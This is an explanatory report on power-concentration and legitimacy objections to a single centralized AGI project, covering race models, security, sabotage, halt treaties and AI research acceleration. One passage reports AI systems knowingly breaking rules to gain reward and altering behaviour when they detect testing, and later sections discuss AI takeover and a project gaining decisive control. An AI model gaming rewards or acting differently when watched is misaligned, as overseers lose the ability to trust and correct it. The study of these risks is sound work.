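# Power concentration and legitimacy objections to a single centralized AGI project

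## What is a single centralized AGI project, and what are the objections to it?

A single centralized AGI project is an arrangement in which only one organization in a country, a bloc of allied countries or the whole world builds the most advanced artificial intelligence. No such arrangement exists today, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other American and Chinese companies compete to build the strongest systems. Some people who think advanced AI could end in catastrophe regard this competition as a large part of the danger, and have argued that one careful and well-guarded project should do the work instead. Others want a single project in order to beat a rival country. Critics of both groups ask what the people in charge of such a project could do with it, and who gave them the right to run it.

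Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary and some official texts set the bar higher. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person or human organization. A project could build AGI but fail at alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers intend. The fear of catastrophe is mostly about this failure.

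Two further terms concern secrecy. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. Closure is a project's ability to keep its research and code from outsiders. A project might guard its weights well and still lack closure if its researchers publish ideas that would let a competent rival train a similar model.

### Four kinds of single project

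The phrase "single project" covers four arrangements, and an argument that works for one of them often fails for another.

The simplest version is a dominant company that pulls ahead until its competitors give up or it can use its lead to stop them. Nobody outside the company has to agree to this beforehand. The company still answers to its board, its owners and the law of its home country, for as long as they can hold it to account.

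Leading companies might instead merge, pooling their staff, computers and models. This is an old idea in the industry. Tech Brew, summarizing a New Yorker investigation of OpenAI, reports that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, argued while at OpenAI for a "merge and assist" clause in its charter, a promise to stop competing with, and help, a safety-minded rival that was close to AGI. A full merger of the big laboratories would be much harder to arrange. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), asks whether OpenAI would accept Google's leadership of a joint laboratory, or Google OpenAI's, and adds that a merger might only move the struggle for power from the market into the new institution.

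In a national project, one government runs or commissions the only AGI effort in its country. In an international project, several states do this together. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, has described possible forms of an international project, from a United Nations body to a coalition led by the United States. *An international project to develop AGI*, published by Forethought, includes a draft treaty for such a project.

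Who owns or directs AI development is a separate question from how many organizations carry it out. A government could control AI through three competing laboratories that it owns, without a single project, and a private company could become the only serious developer with no state involvement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes an intermediate case, in which the US government brings AGI development into a single project under its direct control, possibly using the Defense Production Act. That law lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defense, and lets the President control the distribution of essential supplies and facilities. If the government used the law to take up the computing power needed to train frontier models, nobody else could train one, so the effect would be close to a ban even though the companies would remain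 in private hands.

Public ownership may partly answer the objection that nobody authorized the project, but it does not create a rival that could check the project.

The project's geographic scope also matters. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is about merging Western efforts, which would leave Chinese developers outside. Such a project would still be in a race with developers abroad, so its supporters cannot simply assume that it would have time to be careful.

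### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

The best-known attempt to list what a trustworthy project would need is *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky is a founder of the field of AI alignment and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. He often complained that there were no "good projects" to join, and wrote the text in November 2017 to answer an AI researcher who had asked what qualities one would have. MIRI's staff tried for years to produce a revision they were happy with but failed, and released the draft in May 2022 with only light editing.

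The six dimensions, in paraphrase, are these:

- Trustworthy command: the people with legal and practical control, up to the final board, understand how difficult and dangerous alignment is.
- Closure: everyone on the project accepts secrecy, and information goes only to those who need it.
- Operational security: not even a major government could quietly steal the code without an unusual effort.
- Common good commitment: leaders and staff are credibly committed to the welfare of everyone, now and in the very long run.
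- Alignment mindset: a person able to invent deep new safety measures has technical control, and all the staff expect the task to be terribly hard.
- Resources: the project has enough computing power, talent and unpublished insight to stay a year or more ahead of less cautious competitors.

Yudkowsky graded each dimension in steps, from "token" through "improving" to "adequate" and sometimes beyond. None of the grades for the first five dimensions requires the project to be the only one. The idea of a single project first appears at the top of the resources scale.

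Yudkowsky's "adequate" project has a two-year lead over its competitors, and it is not obvious that they could catch up even if they tried. He wanted this lead so that a careful team could spend time on safety without a careless one overtaking it. In 2017 he thought DeepMind, now part of Google, was the obvious candidate, and wrote that anyone else would have to get ahead of DeepMind, merge with it, or persuade its head, Demis Hassabis, to keep more of its research closed.

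At the "excellent" level, there is one major project that a substantial part of the research community regards as "The Good Project." Good people join it and think it unwise to compete with it. Its main competitors still exist but lack the money or talent to keep up.

The level above this, which Yudkowsky labeled "unrealistic", is a single global Manhattan Project, named for the American wartime program that built the atomic bomb. It would have orders of magnitude more computing power and research talent than anyone else, something would keep other projects from starting, and it could take ten or more extra years to get alignment right. It would also not answer to leaders without a commitment to the common good, among whom he counted Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and the UN Security Council. He told readers not to try to create such a project, because he thought an attempt would only produce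 a more formidable competitor building unaligned AGI. If that competitor did solve alignment, he thought the people likely to be in command might use the result to cause enormous suffering.

So the text that people most often connect with the idea of one trusted project contains a blunt warning against the global, government-backed form of it. Yudkowsky also warned about mergers. If a project with adequate closure joins one with weaker closure, he argued, the combined project has the weaker grade, because the secretive part is now a silo within a leaky organization. The same applies to security and the other dimensions.

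The list is one man's judgment, not the result of a study of past projects, and parts of it are very personal. He wrote that, as things stood, a project would get the right alignment mindset essentially by trusting him or his colleague Nate Soares, with the researcher Paul Christiano as a possible exception. The dimensions also cover whether the people in command deserve trust, but not whether anybody outside the project has agreed to put them in command.

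### Proposals since 2024

For years, a fairly small number of AI safety researchers discussed this idea. In November 2024, people with other concerns brought it to the US Congress. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. All 12 members of the Commission, an advisory body that Congress set up in 2000, voted to approve the report. The Commission defined AGI more strictly than most researchers do, as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

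Despite the name, the Commission probably was not asking for a single project in the sense used here. It wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies." It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI-related goods a "DX rating," which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the program would have to run through contracts with AI companies, as the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had, and that the Commission had left the details to the executive. Such a program could pay several competing companies at once, or it could become a single project if officials put all the contracts in one place.

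The Commission's motive also differed from Yudkowsky's. He wanted a lead to allow time for caution, while the Commission wanted the United States to reach AGI before China. When Axios asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken granted that there were risks along the way, but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. His answer addresses which country should have AGI, but not how to align it.

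Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and argues that the nuclear analogy is misdirecting AI policy. She finds the analogy useful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that others might use to harm millions.

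The subject came up inside OpenAI in October 2026, when chief executive Sam Altman told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The article cites two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, and OpenAI has not published the remarks as its strategy, so the details deserve some caution. Later accounts in English and Chinese agree on the main points.

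Altman preferred an international agency that could enforce safety standards, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. He had publicly proposed something similar in 2023. Under this plan, existing companies would keep building AI, subject to inspection, so it is an alternative to a single project.

What he called the "Demis plan," after Hassabis, would merge the main laboratories or route their work through a shared institution like CERN, the particle physics laboratory that a group of mostly European states funds. The institution would supply new models to participating countries.

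The "Eliezer plan" was the most extreme version of the dominant-company scenario. One developer gets AI that can improve itself, grows overwhelmingly rich, and uses its wealth to cut every rival off from computing power. The phrase attributed to Altman is "melt everyone else's GPUs," meaning the chips on which AI models run. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." According to 龙玥 (Long Yue), in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, he said he had included it only for completeness, and some employees took it as a dig at Anthropic, whose leading figures have past ties to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

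Neither label fits the person it was given to very well. Huxiu points out that Hassabis's formal proposal of July 2026 was much milder, a standards body to which companies would at first voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Yudkowsky did write about burning all GPUs in 2022, but he did so to illustrate how drastic an act might be needed to stop others from building dangerous AI, and he said at the time that he was not recommending it. Yudkowsky's label still has some basis, because he assumed in his 2017 text that the first successful project would have to prevent everyone else from building something catastrophic, and that it would hold a veto over other uses of AGI.

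Altman reportedly said that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to promote. He also said that an agency or a merger would take a lot of coordination, and that in the meantime OpenAI could not let its competitors gain on it. Every other company can make the same argument, so a company may still try to lead even if its head thinks one dominant company would be terrible.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's next public step, a post of November 30 by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and that developers show they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company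 that exceeded it.

### The objections

Critics of a single project make four main objections.

The power concentration objection is that whoever controls the only AGI could come to dominate every other company, institution and government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI would become a world government in practice without anyone planning it.

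The legitimacy objection is that a handful of people would make irreversible decisions for everyone else, who never gave them that right.

One objection is that a secretive team chosen for its shared beliefs would be bad at noticing its own mistakes. This is a concern about groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the poor decisions close-knit groups make when agreement crowds out criticism.

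The monoculture objection is that if all the most advanced AI comes from one design, one method or one set of values, a single flaw affects every system at once.

Of these objections, the concentration of power has so far mattered most to people who have weighed the overall case for and against a single project. Forethought found it very unclear whether one western project would be better or worse than several, but tentatively opposed it because of the risk from concentrated power.

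## What would one project gain in safety and security?

People who support a single project despite the danger of concentrated power mostly do so because it could allow more time for safety work. A developer with no close rival can stop, test a system and start over, which it may feel unable to do when a rival is a few weeks behind. Advocates also expect one well-guarded project to lose fewer secrets to spies than half a dozen companies would.

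### The dangerous year

Yudkowsky's argument about time, near the end of his 2017 text, depends on a forecast about the order of events. In the scenario he thought most likely, the leading project has to spend at least a year with an AGI that it cannot yet align well enough to use, even for the limited purpose of preventing anyone else from destroying the world soon afterward. But anyone who has the code during that time can destroy the world at once by removing the safety measures, giving up transparency for capability, and running the system at full power.

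Yudkowsky wanted a careful project to have a lead because it would need a year of work before its system was useful, and a careless project would skip that work. A careless project only six months behind would therefore have a useful system first. He also expected alignment to rule out many designs, and thought a project would often have to sacrifice capability to keep its system understandable, so caution would slow it down long before that final year of work.

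This is also why he wanted the project's work kept secret. If the code leaked widely during the dangerous year, he thought catastrophe would follow automatically. If it leaked only to several intelligence agencies, he still thought catastrophe very likely, because at least one government would get the argument about alignment wrong and each would fear the others. Even a leak of ideas alone might be enough, since he guessed that someone with the project's key ideas and lessons could build an unalignable AGI sooner and with a tenth of the labor.

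The step to a single veto is less obvious. Yudkowsky expected the first usable AGI to be far weaker than a superintelligence, because its designers would have given up so much capability for transparency. It could not defend anyone against a real superintelligence, so its operators would have to stop anyone from building one. It also could not monitor other AGI projects discreetly while leaving them free to do useful work. The monitoring would have to be so heavy that running any further AGI task on the original system would be simpler and safer. One group would therefore decide what superhuman science and engineering anybody did. He thought this would hold even if other people had AGI under tight monitoring, since somebody would still need the power to stop them from removing too many safeguards.

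The value of a lead depends on how much longer it takes to learn to align a system than to build it. A long lead adds little safety if developers learn both at about the same time, and a two-year lead is not enough if alignment takes ten years longer. Yudkowsky's figure of one year is his own expectation, which he did not derive from anything. Recent experience supports a weaker claim, that AI capabilities can advance faster than developers' ability to control them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points to AI systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and to advanced models that can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behavior in response. This evidence falls well short of showing that there would be a year in which someone who stole a system could end the world with it.

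Yudkowsky did not treat his own argument as a reason to found a world project, and he warned against both founding one and taking smaller steps in that direction. Military-grade security would earn his top grade for operational security, but he found it hard to see how a project could seek it without doing more harm than good, because an organization able to provide it was unlikely to have trustworthy leaders. He imagined Iceland's government suddenly understanding the problem and sheltering a project, but thought that even trying to arrange this would probably make things worse. He also warned that any new organization or government persuaded to start a project would, by default, have the wrong attitude to alignment.

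The veto made the choice of leaders matter even more. For example, the people operating the first AGI could forbid others to use such systems to enhance human intelligence or to build a better AGI. Yudkowsky thought that a bad decision here could permanently destroy most of the value of the future. So his argument supports a long lead for a careful group, most plausibly a company that was already ahead, much more than it supports a government project.

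### What happens when teams race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the tradeoff between speed and safety. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

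A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The importance of skill is µ. When µ is high, cutting corners gains a team very little, but when µ is low, a mediocre team can win by taking risks.

The three authors worked out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. If it wins instead of an equally safe rival, it gains s − s(1 − e), which is se. But it has also added ε to the chance of disaster in the event that it wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so

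s = µ/(en)

and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, every team chooses total safety. Otherwise the danger grows with the number of teams and with their enmity.

If each team instead knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety s = x/K, where K = en − e + 1, or total safety if x is larger than K. Weak teams therefore take more risks than strong ones. The chance of disaster is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) if µ is below K, and Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

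In the last case everyone knows everything, and what matters is the gap ∆ between the two best teams. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − ∆. This stops being worthwhile when s − ∆ is no more than s(1 − e), the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as ∆/e, up to a maximum of 1. As in Yudkowsky's point about lead time, a team can be careful when it is far ahead but takes almost no precautions when it is barely ahead. The overall chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e. If µ is higher, the chance is that expression plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

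With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Going from five teams to two makes the race safer in every column, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. Lower enmity also helps, sometimes as much. However, more teams can be safer if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five, because only weak teams gamble and the best of five is seldom weak.

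The formulas also show how a merger could backfire. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, the danger depends on the number of teams, n, multiplied by their enmity, e. Three teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 33% chance of disaster at µ = 1. If two of them merge and this makes the third fully hostile, the chance rises to 50%. A national project might have this effect if it ended competition between companies at home but frightened a foreign government.

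Secrecy also has mixed effects. Risk is lowest when no team knows anyone's capabilities, including its own, but a real project is likely to know something about its own, so its practical choice is whether to hide them from others. For two fully hostile teams with µ = 3, keeping capabilities private cuts the chance of disaster from about 30% to 15%. For the less hostile pair in the last row of the table, privacy raises the chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to agree to slow down.

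In the model, a lone team has no rivals to beat, so it chooses total safety and the chance of disaster is zero. This result gives little reassurance, because the model assumes that any team willing to go slowly can achieve total safety. Yudkowsky feared that a project could try very hard and still fail. The model includes the danger of haste but not of honest error, so it omits the chance that at least one of several projects fails despite its care. It also leaves out everyone outside the race, including the people the winner might rule, although it does count a rival's dislike of the winner.

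### One target or several

A lead in AGI is worth little if a rival can steal the technology. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively oppose a single Western project in their analysis for Forethought, but they treat the security argument for one fairly. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money for security than any one of several smaller projects. If it worked closely with the US government, it could draw on the best protection the state can provide.

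A national project, or a merged company with very close ties to the state, would have that last advantage, but a dominant private company would not get it automatically. To meet Yudkowsky's standard for adequate security, a company would need government-style screening of all staff, guards with security clearance, and an isolated server room instead of a commercial cloud service.

Hadshar and Davidson's most important reply is that a single project is a more valuable target, so foreign agencies would attack it harder, and perhaps earlier, before its defenses were in place. Another is that a single project could give spies more ways in if it ended up much larger than the separate projects would have been together. A merger reduces the number of security systems, but the number of employees and buildings depends on the size of the whole effort.

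They also point out that the state does not have to merge companies to protect them. It could provide strong security to several projects, or require it and leave them to pay. The companies would stand to lose a great deal of money if they were not allowed to continue. Better technology might also make good security cheaper for everyone. Hadshar and Davidson admit that they are not security experts, and that one way their overall verdict could be wrong is if one project could be secure enough but several could not.

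They think a single project's weights would probably be harder to steal but more attractive to thieves. They therefore distinguish China from weaker attackers. A criminal group or small state may be unable to get past the stronger defenses however much it wants the weights, so centralizing probably helps keep dangerous AI from such groups and states. The benefit is much less certain against China, which has both the means and a growing motive to steal the weights. Yet China is the main concern of many supporters of a national project.

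*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is more skeptical about extreme security. Isolated networks and constant surveillance are expensive and may put off talented researchers. People can still make mistakes, take bribes, give in to blackmail or act on their convictions, and the original Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union. Putting everything in a few well-guarded places also makes it easier for an enemy to destroy the program in one attack, a risk that tighter security does not remove.

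### How rival countries might react

Supporters of a national project answer the objection that it would still be racing China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that the United States should build "a healthy lead" and use part of it for alignment work during an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability caused by AI improving AI. Washington could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

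Pooling the country's computing power might well produce such a lead. As Forethought explains, speeding up could then reduce racing, since a country that is far ahead has room to slow down later. But the lead depends on what both countries do. China might centralize in response, and might do it faster and better. The American project might lose time to bureaucracy or have fewer new ideas without competition at home. China might also try to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

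The project might not use even a large lead to improve safety, because a government that set it up to beat China would find it politically awkward to stop while it was winning. Forethought's best guess is that centralizing would intensify the race with China and would not greatly reduce the risk of AI takeover, in which humans lose control to AI systems with goals of their own. Rendall and colleagues are also doubtful about Aschenbrenner's plan, which assumed that an American government would want to use its lead for safety. They write that the Trump administration has declared its wish to dominate AI but has shown little concern about alignment.

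Besides speeding up its own work, a rival might act against the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the plan for one project to dominate advanced AI the "monopoly strategy" and consider it dangerous. They picture the US government sending AI chips and top researchers to a compound in the desert. Many of those researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and satellites could easily see the site. China would have reason to act against the project because the Americans could dictate terms to China if they kept control of a superintelligence, and China might be destroyed along with everyone else if they lost control.

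Hendrycks and his coauthors expect rivals to respond with sabotage. An intelligence agency might begin by spying, then use insiders or hackers to spoil a training run without anyone noticing. Open cyberattacks on power stations or cooling systems could come next, and missile strikes on data centers after that. Burying the data centers would not solve the problem, since construction could take three to five times as long as usual, bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and give rivals many chances for sabotage. Hendrycks and his coauthors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it already exists and could be stable if each side knows what would provoke the other.

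Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma. If China can steal the project's work, the United States has no lead, but if it cannot, China has a reason to attack. They see only three reasons China might not attack. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but the buildings, electricity use and supply chains would be hard to conceal. Or China might expect to win, but that would require a close race with no time to spare for safety.

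The reasoning is coherent, but it holds only if states are rational and well informed and superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Katzke and Futerman take these assumptions from people who want to race. Their evidence about how states would behave is thin. They cite a war game about an AI race in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to military conflict, but players in a game don't face the consequences of a real war.

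Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would go so far. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a program, and it is hard to picture China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. They cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's reply to the sabotage theory, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

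This disagreement complicates the case for a single project. If sabotage works, a national project may never get its lead. If sabotage fails, the project may get its lead, but nothing would then stop it from using that lead to dominate other countries.

Announcing a project might itself create some of the danger. Rendall and colleagues find little sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they think talk of a race could push it into one. In that case, calling for a Manhattan Project would help create the rival that the project was meant to defeat. A project could try to reassure other countries by letting them inspect it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to be able to check which data centers are building destabilizing systems and which are only serving customers. But inspection conflicts with the closure that Yudkowsky thought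 essential. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might one day examine a site's code and report only whether it complies with the rules, though they call this idea speculative.

Whether rivals could instead agree to hold back depends on what they fear most. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back. If the leaders think Chinese domination would be as bad as losing control, they will build their own. But Katzke and Futerman think the overall situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it believes the other will hold back too. In their invented payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expected to gain more by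 racing alone than by mutual restraint would instead be in a prisoner's dilemma, where it races whatever the other does.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when each situation applies. It adapts the Armstrong model to two states that can either pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the two are almost level and the prize for winning matters more to them than the catastrophe, both race. If both fear the catastrophe enough, both pause. In between, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so.

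They also found a fourth possibility, in which the leading country pauses and the country behind takes the opportunity to race. Aschenbrenner's healthy lead may therefore make the leader more careful without making the world safer. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence, but in their model a pause does not look easy. They concede that the conditions for one currently appear limited, though they expect these to improve as more people come to fear a loss of control.

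An international project that included China would avoid much of this trouble, because the main rival would share in the result. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "CERN for AI" of this kind, but say that policymakers have shown less interest in it than in a national project.

### From a trusted project to a halt

Yudkowsky no longer puts his hopes in any trusted project. In the *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, which came after his 2017 text, he said the main obstacle was technical. He said that even a handful of well-coordinated projects could not stop somebody else from building a lethal AGI three months to two years later, and that major governments could not either, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. His 2017 plan had needed the leading project to use its lead to prevent this. Without an AGI that is both safe and strong enough to do so, a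 lead only postpones the disaster. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes careful projects in its warning.

MIRI has moved the same way. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. One is a US national project that races ahead and takes control of AI development everywhere. They prefer an "off switch", meaning the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI work worldwide, followed by an internationally coordinated halt. MIRI's *Summary* of their paper concludes that only this path avoids an unacceptably high risk of catastrophe.

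MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty shows what a halt would involve. The United States and China would sign first. They would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ computing operations, which is less than a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Owners would have to move any cluster of more than 16 top-end AI chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into a monitored facility. The treaty would also outlaw certain kinds of research. If a country or company kept trying to build superintelligence, members could use sanctions against it and, as a last resort, narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks.

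Hendrycks and colleagues dismissed a voluntary moratorium because nobody could verify it and armed forces would want the capabilities it was supposed to stop. MIRI's draft tries to address the first problem by tracking chips and the second by threatening force.

The draft still gives a few people a veto. A council with only two members at the start, the United States and China, would have to agree unanimously, and any permitted training run above 10²² operations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. But these officials could only forbid things and would not control an AGI, which was what Yudkowsky had feared most about a government-run project.

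Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe that the plan they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today. But they acknowledge that new ways of developing AI could make it less effective, and that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

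## How could a technical lead become power over everyone else?

Yudkowsky expected the first successful AGI project to hold a veto over all other projects, and supporters of an American national project expect its lead to let the United States set terms for other countries. Both expectations depend on a lead in AI research becoming power over companies, armies and governments. For that to happen, AI would have to speed up research enough to turn a small lead into a large one, and the large lead would have to be useful outside the laboratory. There is now fairly good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but the rest of the argument is mostly reasoning about situations nobody has seen yet.

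### How a lead of a few months could grow

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. She argues that if AI enormously accelerates AI research, the same lead of a few months becomes a much larger gap in capability. A company that is a few months ahead around the time AI matches human researchers might soon have systems vastly more powerful than any competitor's.

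Suppose two companies follow the same path, one three months behind the other. At the ordinary speed of research, the leader stays three months of progress ahead. Now suppose that a company's progress becomes ten times faster once its AI reaches a certain level. The leader gets there first and makes 30 months of ordinary progress in the three months before its rival arrives. After that both companies move at the faster speed, so the gap stays at 30 months of ordinary progress, even though the rival is still only three months behind by the calendar.

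The leader's advantage in capability is its lead in time multiplied by its recent rate of progress. If research keeps accelerating, that advantage grows even when the lead in time does not.

The example assumes that the rival gets no help from the leader, which may be wrong. A company that is behind can buy access to the leader's models and use them in its own research, or hire the leader's staff. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, podcast host Daniel Filan suggested that job changes and some corporate espionage help stop any one lab from getting very far ahead. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, agreed that job changes narrow the gap somewhat. But the leader could keep its best models for itself, and a closed project would also try to prevent leaks through hiring and espionage.

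The best evidence on the current speed of research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the central estimate, a three-month lead equals almost six months of progress at the old pace.

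There are several reasons to be careful with this number. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other developers. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to 凤凰网's *AI加速自身发展，研究称Anthropic模型改进速度近乎翻倍* (2026), METR also found that AI cannot yet make very important contributions to the most critical stages of training without human help. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check what may be the strongest part of the case.

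To double the speed of progress, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because they also need computing power for their experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code as they did in 2021–2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, shows how much of such a gain can disappear along the way. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI does nothing for the other half, eight times as much code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. He then uses a formula he attributes to Ryan Greenblatt:

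research speed = (labor speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, a 2.8-fold gain in labor makes research only about 1.8 times as fast. The speedup could be smaller still if AI writes wordier code or a lot of code that nobody needed.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from METR's result how much AI must be speeding up researchers' labor. In her simple model, doubling overall progress takes a four- to ninefold speedup in labor at first, and perhaps tenfold by now, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which fits her figure, though METR warns that such reports are unreliable.

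AI may therefore already make some researchers ten times faster without speeding up progress tenfold. Producing the 30-month gap in the example would require labor to speed up about 66-fold under Greenblatt's formula, if computing power stayed the same, and at least a hundredfold under Cotra's assumptions. Both speedups are far larger than today's, although AI labor can grow much faster than a human workforce.

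Forecasters disagree about whether the acceleration will continue. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that if AI automates AI research, the feedback could outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Cotra writes that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a detailed attempt to model an intelligence explosion, carries a disclaimer added in December 2025 that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

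Some careful forecasters, however, have been too conservative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. So a lead of a few months is probably worth more than it was in 2025, but a 30-month gap is still a forecast.

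### From better AI to world government

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar extend the argument in a January 2026 note for Forethought, starting with who controls the AGI. Somebody must decide what values and instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say, including when the instructions are unclear or need to change. If alignment works, the board then controls the AGI and every later system the project builds.

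They next suppose that a large intelligence explosion turns the AGI into a superintelligence. Unless others act quickly, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very fast, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. It could still give power back, for example by publishing its models or handing the weights to political leaders, but it would have become the government of the world in the sense that this choice would belong to the project.

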